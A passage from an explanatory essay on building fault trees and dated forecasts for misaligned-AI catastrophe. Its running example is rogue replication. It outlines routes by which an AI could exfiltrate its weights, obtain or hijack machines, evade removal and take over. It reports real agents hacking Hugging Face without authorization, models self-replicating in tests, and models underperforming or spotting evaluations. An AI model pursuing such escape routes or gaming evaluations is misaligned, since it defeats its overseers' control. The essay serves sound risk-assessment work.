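# Estimating the capabilities a misaligned-AI catastrophe would require, and turning the estimate into a dated forecast

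## What has to be estimated, and in what order

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often want to know how likely it is that an AI system acting against its makers' intentions will cause a disaster by a given year, such as 2030 or 2040. In many scenarios, the answer depends on what AI systems can do. Forecasting one of these scenarios requires estimating which abilities it calls for, when AI will have them, and how likely disaster is once it does. AI companies, non-profit evaluators and forecasting groups each do parts of this work, but they have no agreed method for the whole.

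The AI in these scenarios is *misaligned*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The definition requires neither malice nor consciousness. The report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Training had produced behavior close to what the researchers wanted, and they could see the difference only after they changed the conditions.

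That agent was misaligned but harmless, because all it could do was move around a game. To connect misalignment to disaster, an analyst needs a *threat model*, a causal account of how an AI system could cause a specified harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for cases with an adversary who intends harm, and calls the general exercise risk modelling. The broader definition above suits misalignment better, because no one has to intend the harm.

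A threat model doesn't include a date. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can estimate a yearly rate from past cases. But AI capabilities change from year to year, and people can measure that change. Suppose two people both fear that an AI will escape from its developer's computers. One thinks escape takes the skill of a competent system administrator, and the other thinks it takes a better hacker than any now living. They could agree on every fact about AI progress and still place the event many years apart, and they may not notice why until each says what the AI must be able to do.

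A *capability requirement* is the least an AI system must be able to do for a given scenario to succeed under stated conditions. There is no agreed requirement for the worst cases. The *International AI Safety Report* covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it reports that experts disagree about which combination or level of abilities these would take.

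### The running example

An invented case of *rogue replication* will illustrate the whole method. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires resources, runs copies of itself and avoids shutdown, without human control. To make a copy, the AI has to get its weights (the very large file of numbers that training produces) onto another machine with suitable chips. It then has to keep that machine running, either by paying for it or by stealing it and avoiding notice.

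The example has three conditions, all of them stipulations:

1. No human helper. Nobody knowingly gives the AI money, an account or a copy of its weights. People whom it deceives, or hires under a false name, do not count as helpers.
2. Ordinary security. The companies whose systems the AI must leave or enter protect them about as well as a competently run technology company does in 2026. They have not prepared for this particular event.
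3. No rival AI defending. No other AI system of similar skill is hunting for the copies or closing the holes they use.

The required capabilities change if any of these conditions changes. An accomplice with a credit card would remove some of the hardest steps, and tighter security would add new ones. The third condition is the least realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for investment in AI tools that favour cyber defence. If defenders have such tools, an estimate that leaves them out will set the requirement too low and the forecast date too early.

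Success in the example means only that the copies survive and that nobody can shut them all down. That is bad, but some way short of a catastrophe. What the copies do next, and whether anyone can stop them, has to be estimated separately.

### The chain of estimates

Seven estimates lead from a story to a dated probability, and each uses the one before it.

| Estimate | Question in the running example | Evidence it can have |
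|---|---|---|
| Scenario | How do the copies get out, and what harm follows? | Past incidents, knowledge of how real systems work, argument |
| Component tasks | What jobs must the AI do along the way? | People who do those jobs; trial runs |
| Level and reliability | How well must it do each job, and how rarely may it fail? | Comparison with human workers, expert judgement, the cost of a mistake at each step |
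| Measurable stand-in | Which test result would indicate that level? | Scores of existing models; checks of the test against real work |
| Date of the stand-in | When will AI systems reach that result? | Past trends, forecasters' judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at that level | Will such a system try, will it have the opening, and will defences fail? | Behaviour in tests, incidents, the state of safeguards, a great deal of judgement |
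| Probability by a date | How likely is the catastrophe by, say, the end of 2035? | None of its own: it is arithmetic on the other six |

Evidence is most plentiful for the middle step, estimating what models can do, because anyone with access to a model can test it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for such testing on practical grounds, since a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for its risk but much easier to evaluate. But Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts at quantification are shaped more by which measurements are available than by any causal scenario, and that most of them stop at measuring capability. They point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

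An early mistake also carries through to the later steps. If the analyst overlooks an easy way for the copies to obtain computing power, the tasks, the test and the trend line may all be done well and still describe the wrong thing, and nothing in the later work will reveal the mistake. The order is therefore provisional, and an analyst should expect to go back to the scenario when an incident or a test result does not fit.

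It also helps to ask which of the seven a published forecast is. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads a small non-profit forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told a United States Senate subcommittee that he would guess there is about a 50% chance that AI companies succeed in training AIs to do the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. His figure belongs to the fifth row because it is a date for a capability. A listener who takes it for a 50% chance of catastrophe has skipped the step from capability to catastrophe, which may be small or enormous.

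### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Much of what goes into that skipped step has nothing to do with skill. The *International AI Safety Report* names three factors that loss of control would need: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. In plainer words, the AI must be able, inclined and placed to do it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence in nearly the same way, under means, motive and opportunity. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and its question was whether AI agents inside four companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. (Small ones, plausibly yes; highly robust ones, no.)

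Opportunity is the easiest of the three to confuse with ability. The same model can answer customers' questions in a chat window or manage a company's cloud servers. Its skill is the same in both jobs, but in the second it can create new computing resources and perhaps copy its own weights. Access, tools, money and permissions of this kind are *affordances*, which people can grant or withhold. The distinction is less clear for very skilled models, because a good enough hacker can take access that nobody granted. The running example therefore has to specify the level of security before anyone can say how much skill is enough.

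Inclination is the hardest to measure. A tester can check whether a model is able to copy files to a new server by telling it to do so. Checking whether it would do so unasked requires a situation that the model believes is real, and models increasingly recognise tests. The Singapore Consensus cites a case in which Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being evaluated that the results could not serve as reliable evidence of its alignment. Ability tests can be unreliable too, since in some experiments models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. But testers can at least push a model to do its best at a task, and they have no equivalent way to find out what it would do when left alone.

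Real events mix the three. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. The agents clearly had the ability, the opportunity and some tendency to use them. But breaking into a company is only one component of rogue replication, which also requires copies that survive once people start looking for them. The Singapore Consensus similarly treats laboratory demonstrations of replication and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about separate components, not as proof that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

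Analysts start with ability partly because they can measure it and partly because a system without it could not cause a catastrophe, whatever its inclination or opportunity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument" as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The paper sketches how a developer might use this argument to defend a release, by listing capability red lines and giving evidence that the model crosses none of them. If the argument fails, most of what remains to be estimated is inclination and opportunity. The barriers that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes then become relevant: a poorly aligned system may lack the permissions it needs, its developer may never deploy the dangerous capability, or people may contain the failure.

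### Necessary and sufficient capabilities

An inability argument rules out a scenario by showing that a model lacks a capability the scenario requires. Rogue replication, for example, requires getting computing power outside the developer's network, because the copies have to run on something. If a model cannot do this by any route, it cannot carry out the scenario, and nobody needs to examine its other skills. Passing this one test shows very little about whether a model could carry out the scenario, since many people who can rent a server could not keep a fugitive program running for a month.

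The ability to carry out the entire sequence unaided against realistic defences, from copying the weights to surviving a determined clean-up, is sufficient under the stated conditions, so a model that has it is cause for alarm. A failed attempt at one such sequence shows only that the model cannot succeed by that route.

The same asymmetry holds for probabilities. Let N be a necessary capability, S a sufficient one and T a date. Then

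P(scenario succeeds by T) ≤ P(AI has N by T)

P(AI is able to carry out the scenario by T) ≥ P(AI has S by T)

A necessary capability sets an upper bound on the forecast probability of catastrophe. A sufficient capability sets a lower bound only on the probability that a system could cause one, because a system that is able to replicate, for example, may never try or get the chance. A capability requirement is meant to specify the smallest set of abilities that is sufficient, and there may be several such sets, one for each route to catastrophe.

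A claim that a capability is necessary usually fails because there is another route to the same outcome. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. But an AI could replicate without passing those checks by breaking into other people's machines, and five months later the Hugging Face agents showed that such intrusion was feasible.

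Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model met a similar objection. The company argued that a misaligned AI would need two things to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Tests indicated that the model fell short, so the company concluded that it could not cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples of severe harm without stealth. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither event involved concealment. In both, someone with privileged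 access made a bad change and ordinary controls did not stop it.

The objection succeeds against the claim that severe harm requires stealth, as written, because the claim doesn't specify how large the harm must be. The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths. CrowdStrike meets that threshold but Knight Capital does not, and neither comes close to what DeepMind elsewhere used the phrase to mean, which is incidents that significantly harm humanity. Harm on that scale would probably take longer and give people time to react, so stealth may well be necessary for it.

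A capability can be necessary for one scenario and irrelevant to another, so reassuring people requires covering every plausible scenario, while raising the alarm requires only one that works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that for deliberate misuse, once a model reaches a capability threshold, inability arguments no longer suffice and the developer must add safeguards. The risk may still be low even then. METR judged it to be low for Anthropic's models of July 2026, though it thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

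### Who makes the estimates, and what depends on them

AI companies make the estimates with the most immediate effect. Several have published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they think a model needs additional safety measures. Whether a model is found to be above or below a threshold can determine whether a system that cost billions of dollars goes on sale. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and bears the cost of a delay. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case name confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as hazards.

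Outside evaluators exist partly to offset them. These evaluators have less to lose from an unwelcome answer but have often seen less of the evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to close that gap when it gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Risk modellers, such as the group SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, try to connect the whole chain. They have a growing audience in Europe, where the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Forecasters mostly work on dates, which legislators use to judge how long they have to act.

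These users worry about different mistakes. A company that sets the requirement too high will release a model it should have held back. If a forecaster sets it too low, the predicted year will pass without a catastrophe, and fewer people will listen to the next warning.

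## Breaking a scenario into tasks

Nobody can responsibly test whether an AI would survive for months on the open internet, so analysts split such a scenario into tasks small enough to test, like renting a server or installing a program. They start with the end state, ask what must have happened just before it, and repeat the question for each answer until they reach tasks that a person could do and a tester could score.

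### Working backwards

A more extreme end state requires a more capable AI, so the choice of end state affects the estimate. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, warns against considering only AIs that gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough to dominate the world completely. An AI with only a *major strategic advantage* could not do that but could still cause a catastrophe. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, gives the example of an AI that acts too early and launches a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people. An analyst who had defined the end state as world domination would count this as a failed attempt and overestimate the capabilities a catastrophe requires.

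The end state in the running example still needs a duration, because copies that vanish over a weekend are only a nuisance. We therefore also stipulate that three months after the first copy leaves, copies are still running on machines the developer does not control, and nobody can shut them all down.

The analyst works backwards from the end state to list the events that could lead to it, then asks whether the end state could still come about without each one. If it could not, the analyst uses AND to join that event to the others that must happen. If another event could take its place, the analyst joins the two with OR. An AI has to manage every task joined by AND, but only the easiest of the tasks joined by OR.

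For each task, the analyst then records what the AI has to do, how well it has to do it, and which affordances it is assumed to have. These affordances can change the task. An AI with a company account can rent a server in a few clicks, but one without an account must first get money and pass an identity check under a false name. Touzet and colleagues would add the barriers, which are the points where a safeguard may hold or fail. They say a well-formed scenario also names the initiating hazard, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, and the final harm.

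### Fault trees, event trees and control loops

Safety engineers have done this kind of work for decades, and Touzet and colleagues review which safety-engineering tools suit AI. A *fault tree* follows the backward procedure just described. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and traces it down to root causes through AND and OR gates. The analyst can then identify the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. Most basic events in a tree for rogue replication are tasks the AI completes, rather than failures as in a power station. Each minimal cut set is therefore a list of tasks that are together just enough for rogue replication, which is the capability requirement for one route.

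A tree that mixes AND and OR gates needs brackets to show which conditions belong together. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election: the AI makes convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR micro-targeting delivers the material to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify it. If AND binds first, as it does in most logical notation, amplification alone is enough to destabilize the election, even if the AI has made no fakes. They more likely mean that the fakes must exist, escape detection and then reach voters through either micro-targeting or amplification. It is only a sketch, but the AI would need very different capabilities under the two readings.

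An *event tree* runs forwards from one initiating event, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. If an agent starts copying its weights to an outside machine, the tree might branch on whether an alarm goes off, whether someone then checks it within the hour, and whether the owner of the outside machine responds to a call. By following these branches, analysts can find tasks that a backward analysis easily misses, such as moving a very large file without setting off the alarm. They often combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain why a given safeguard fails. Later they can attach a probability to each branch, though the branches are rarely independent.

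An analyst using either kind of tree looks for something that breaks, but *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) also covers disasters in which nothing breaks. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a person or program gives instructions to a process and gets feedback from it. The analyst then looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and asks what could lead the person or program to give them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, stress that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

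Applying STPA to the running example reveals an easier way for the AI to get the weights. Suppose the developer lets an agent manage its backups. The agent asks to add a new storage site, and an engineer with forty other requests to read approves it because it looks routine. The weights then leave through an authorized channel, so no access control has failed. The engineer is not a helper under the first condition, because nobody knowingly gave the AI anything. An analyst who had written "skilled intruder" beside this task should now add "or a competent administrator whose requests get approved", which takes much less skill. Barrett and colleagues worked out the method only for a simple loop with one controller. They leave systems of many agents to later work and call the method's use on far more capable AI an open question.

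### The running example as a tree

With those additions, the tree for rogue replication looks like this:

(copy secret weights out OR download published ones)
AND ((get money AND rent machines) OR break into servers OR break into household devices)
AND install working copies
AND (stay hidden OR replace lost copies faster than people remove them)
AND keep going for three months

All the entries below are stipulations, and the levels are first guesses.

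| Task | When the AI needs it | Level | Affordances assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights out | The developer keeps them secret | Skilled intruder, or administrator whose requests get approved | Works inside the developer's network and can run code |
| Download the weights | The developer has published them | Any computer user | Internet access |
| Get money | It rents its machines | Freelancer or petty fraudster who can cover the rent | Internet access, no bank account |
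| Rent machines | It rents its machines | Someone who can pass identity checks under a false name | Money it has already obtained |
| Break into servers | It steals large machines | Professional intruder | Internet access |
| Break into household devices | It steals small ones, and the model is small enough to fit | Modest intruder who is also a good engineer | Internet access |
| Install working copies | Always | System administrator facing unfamiliar hardware | Control of the machines |
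| Stay hidden | It cannot outpace removal | Intruder who can evade a professional search | None beyond what it has taken |
| Replace lost copies | It cannot stay hidden | Whatever the chosen way of getting machines takes, done repeatedly and fast | None beyond what it has taken |
| Keep going | Always | Someone who could run a small business alone and remotely | None beyond what it has taken |

Writing out the tree exposes a gap in the first condition, that nobody knowingly gives the AI a copy of its weights. If a developer publishes the weights, an AI that downloads them still meets the condition, because the developer didn't give them to the AI in particular.

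Two ways to get the weights, three ways to get machines and two ways to survive make twelve minimal sets. A model with secret weights faces six of them, and all six contain the same three tasks: copying the weights out, installing copies and keeping going. Those three are therefore necessary capabilities for that model, and an inability argument could rest on any one of them. Renting machines appears in only two of the six. A developer who shows that its model fails identity checks has closed a third of the routes, and perhaps the least important third. An AI that can get a closely watched file out of its developer's network can probably also break into somebody's neglected server. (Probably, because on the developer's network it starts from the inside.)

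The level for keeping going is the least certain entry. A commenter on *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the January 2026 announcement of a website that tracks progress towards AI takeover, explained METR's thinking and pointed out that people can't really start viable companies on plans that take only about a week of work. An AI that did the equivalent while evading detection throughout would need to exploit its own advantages and to have overcome much of its present weakness against adversaries.

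### RepliBench and later measurements

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a benchmark called RepliBench (2025) on a very similar breakdown. It has 20 evaluations of skills that self-replication would require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results on 11 of them in four groups: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

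An average score of 60% is hard to interpret when an agent must complete every task. For example, hypothetical scores of 95%, 85%, 45% and 15% average 60%, but an agent with those scores would very rarely get through all four stages in one attempt. The real results were also uneven. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep their access. The institute used simplified versions of the real tasks, judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time, and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

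Public results soon went out of date. In spring 2026, the latest score on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page was 13 months old (68%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). By then, researchers were starting to measure several steps in a row. In earlier demonstrations of replication, the agent started with access to the target machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) required the agent to break into a machine, transfer a full set of weights and start a working copy. In one demonstration, the copy did the same to another machine, and the chain ran for three hops. GPT-5 never succeeded, and Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4 reached 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, an openly published model running on a single data-center chip.

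In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers studied whether AI models could replicate on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). A small model, with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match them by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A model replicating this way might be slow, taking days to double its number of copies, but it would have no central point to switch off.

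These results show that breaking in, copying and installing now work in sequence at least some of the time, so the main doubt is now about the end of the tree. Getting a copy to run is still far short of keeping it running for three months while people hunt for it, and there is little evidence on that. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They found two on autonomous replication, with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative". Those systems are older than GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, but their findings on realism still matter. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous properties. Testing the last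 two tasks in the tree under real conditions would require releasing the copies.

### What a full takeover would take

Rogue replication is not itself a catastrophe. Several writers have listed what an AI would need to take control of the world, and their lists differ greatly, mostly because they assume different routes to takeover.

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. That high threshold makes sense for his scenario, in which one AI that starts with little defeats everybody else. But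 the AI need not begin with all six. Researchers build a system that becomes good at improving itself, and it acquires the missing powers that way before it prepares in secret and then acts openly. The AI may therefore need only one skill at the start, AI research, in which case a forecaster who waits for evidence of the other five will be late.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer and humans to a man and a mouse, and Davis asked whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse. If Davis is right, an AI that succeeds at self-improvement does not automatically gain the other superpowers, and an analyst has to add them back to the tree as separate tasks.

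Holden Karnofsky reached takeover without any superpowers. Writing on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could win by numbers. Training an advanced model takes far more computation than running it. The number of copies a developer could run for a year is therefore roughly

copies = computation used in training ÷ computation to run one copy for a year

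Using estimates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies of the first human-level system could be run, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The figure depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If a copy needed ten times as much as he assumed, there would be tens of millions, still far more than the staff of any company.

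In this route each AI needs the abilities of a well-paid remote worker, and people supply most of what Bostrom's AI has to get for itself. Developers make the copies because they are profitable, and businesses give them jobs, accounts and perhaps robots. The AIs still need somewhere safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property, or pretend to work normally on their owners' servers. They also have to act together against humans, which he assumes for the sake of argument. A capability estimate based on his essay should count this as a hard task, since millions of copies would have to coordinate without people finding out in time.

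Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and create few AIs. A single system would then have to multiply on its own, though it would face little competition for server space. In stories that begin with one AI of roughly human ability, the AI usually steals money, breaks into a second data center before its developer notices anything odd, and spreads to countries whose governments don't trust one another enough to shut it down together. This scenario depends on the AI copying its own weights, which Karnofsky's profitable AIs hardly need to do. Calling such an AI "human-level" can mislead, because an AI that succeeds in these stories is often average at most things but better than any human at hacking.

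The website TakeOverBench, run by the campaign groups PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, links four takeover scenarios to capabilities from a 2023 paper on extreme risks. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction and takeover by persuasion both require situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense and self-proliferation, among other capabilities. Takeover by self-improvement requires only AI development, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's story. Takeover by collusion requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy, but not cyber-offense or self-proliferation, because the AIs already hold powerful positions. The collusion scenario, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, cites Karnofsky among its sources.

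TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* claims that takeovers like the one it describes become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. That claim can't be assessed without knowing what level of each capability is required, since current models have some situational awareness and some skill at AI development. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* concedes that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are. Without these thresholds, the lists are useful mainly for comparing routes to takeover.

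The comparison does show that the fewer affordances people give an AI, the more skill it needs to take power. Bostrom's lone system is at one extreme, since it has to outdo civilization. Stories in which people hand over one decision after another because they benefit from doing so, until they can no longer take them back, are at the other. The AIs in those stories need almost no ability to seize power, only enough competence at ordinary work for people to keep delegating to them. Two analysts can therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still disagree by decades about when a takeover would happen, because they expect people to give AIs different amounts of power.

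### How finely to divide the tasks

An analyst has to decide when to stop splitting a scenario into smaller tasks. "Obtain computing power" is too vague to score, so the analyst might split it into tasks such as "pass the identity check at a cloud company." That task is easy to score, fraud investigators can say how hard it is, and a tester can repeat it ten times in an afternoon. Scoring small tasks separately also shows where a model fails, which a single score for the whole scenario would not.

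But fine steps tend to specify the method as well as the goal. A test of whether an agent can pass identity checks leaves out theft, and a decomposition that assumes data-center chips leaves out Zhou and Freeman's household devices. The running example also leaves out a method, because it defines a copy as a copy of the weights. An agent could instead copy only its program and notes, and pay a company to run the model. Such a copy would be easier to shut down, since the company could close the account, but making it wouldn't require stealing the weights.

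Missing routes bias the estimate in a known direction. Suppose that one scale of difficulty fits all the tasks. Then

level required by tasks joined by AND = the highest level among them

level required by tasks joined by OR = the lowest level among them

The tasks in the running example might have these difficulties out of ten, invented here for a model with secret weights: copying the weights out 7, renting machines (including getting the money) 6, breaking into servers 6, breaking into household devices 5, installing copies 4, staying hidden 9, replacing lost copies 6, keeping going 7. The scenario then requires level 7. An analyst who overlooked replacing lost copies would think the AI had to stay hidden, and would report 9. Forgetting household devices would leave the estimate at 7, because other steps are harder anyway. Overlooking an alternative can raise the estimate but never lower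 it. Overlooking an AND task has the opposite effect and can make the scenario look too easy.

The formula overestimates the AI in one respect, because it treats a system that can do each task as able to do them all in sequence, which Zhou and Freeman's small models could not do.

Analysts can reduce the bias by naming each task for what it achieves, such as "get computing power for a month", and listing the known methods under it. Testers can also give an agent the goal in a sealed environment and let it choose the method, which sometimes reveals a branch missing from the tree. Finally, analysts can add a branch labelled "some other way" to every OR in the tree. Nobody can test an AI on that branch, so analysts have to judge its difficulty, but leaving it out assumes that no undiscovered route is easier than the listed ones.

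## Deciding how reliable the AI must be

Even small failure rates add up when an AI has to complete every task in one run. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the AI succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 steps is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To complete the plan 80% of the time, the AI needs a success rate at each step of

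0.8^(1/20) ≈ 0.989

The AI can then fail at only about one step in 90, instead of one in 20. Testers can easily miss a difference of that size. If they run a step ten times, an AI with a 95% success rate will succeed in all ten runs 60% of the time and look perfect.

The 36% figure depends on the steps failing independently. If every failure came from one weakness that appears in 5% of runs, a run that passed the first step would also pass the rest, so 95% of runs would complete the plan. The success rate for real plans is probably between these two figures.

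In the running example, keeping copies going for three months has no obvious number of steps, but an analyst could count days instead. If we assume the AI has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, it lasts 90 days about 40% of the time. For it to last that long 80% of the time, its chance of a fatal mistake each day can be at most about 1 in 400.

### A constant rate of failure

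Counting hours instead of days would change both the number of steps and the success rate needed at each. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a model that avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It starts from an agent's 50% *time horizon*, H, which is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Ord assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of that human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

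S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days.

To find the horizon for some other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = H × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 H, the 90% horizon 0.15 H and the 99% horizon 0.014 H. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could do tasks of about three hours at 80% reliability, an hour and a half at 90%, and less than nine minutes at 99%. Requiring higher reliability also makes the forecast date later. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents will reach any given length at 99% reliability about four years after they reach it at 50%.

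### Why measured horizons don't fit

METR measured both horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The 50% horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes and the 80% horizon about 30 minutes, a ratio of roughly 0.19. Ord's model predicts 52 minutes at 80%, which is within METR's margin of error of 9 to 80 minutes, so this result alone doesn't refute the model. But METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% ones, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. Agents fail short tasks and complete long ones more often than the model predicts.

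Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's reanalysis, which adds a parameter k to the curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

However, the same pattern would appear if the failure rate stayed constant within each task but differed between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works on a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards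 of AI agents* that a mixture of constant failure rates can exactly reproduce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, so such a curve can't rule this possibility out.

Zhao looked for better evidence in repeated runs of the same task. Suppose an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks. If they are all equally hard for it, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time. The agreement between runs therefore indicates how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and how much is left for a changing failure rate to explain. Zhao found no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results pointed towards a rising failure rate. In the second release, that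 result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. Even if the result is real, it could mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

A more direct test is to lengthen the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this for 36 combinations of model and task. In 28, the best fit was a geometric decline, which is what a constant failure rate produces. In the others, the agent did almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Ord's first model may therefore describe many individual tasks better than it describes METR's whole collection. But it is risky to use for long plans, because an agent that has shown no decline so far may be close to the length at which it fails abruptly.

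### How uncertain the high-reliability figures are

The curves differ most at the reliability levels that matter for a plan that gets only one attempt. The table shows three of them, calculated from METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The constant-rate curve uses only the 50% horizon, and the other two use both the 50% and 80% horizons. All values at 90% and 99% are extrapolated.

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
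|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 42 min | 2 h 42 min |
| 80% | 52 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 90% | 25 min | 10 min | 11 min |
| 99% | 2 min 21 s | 18 s | 36 s |

The last two columns differ by a factor of two at 99%. In the fits to the full data that Ord compared, they differed by a factor of 20, and he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". More runs of the same tasks would not resolve this uncertainty. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, no model could score 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

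Even the 80% figure depends on the choice of curve. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there can distort the rest of the curve. When METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a small change in success rate can move a horizon in that range a long way. An analyst who needs an 80% figure should use a range, and one who needs a 99% figure has to rely mostly on judgment.

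### Retries and detection

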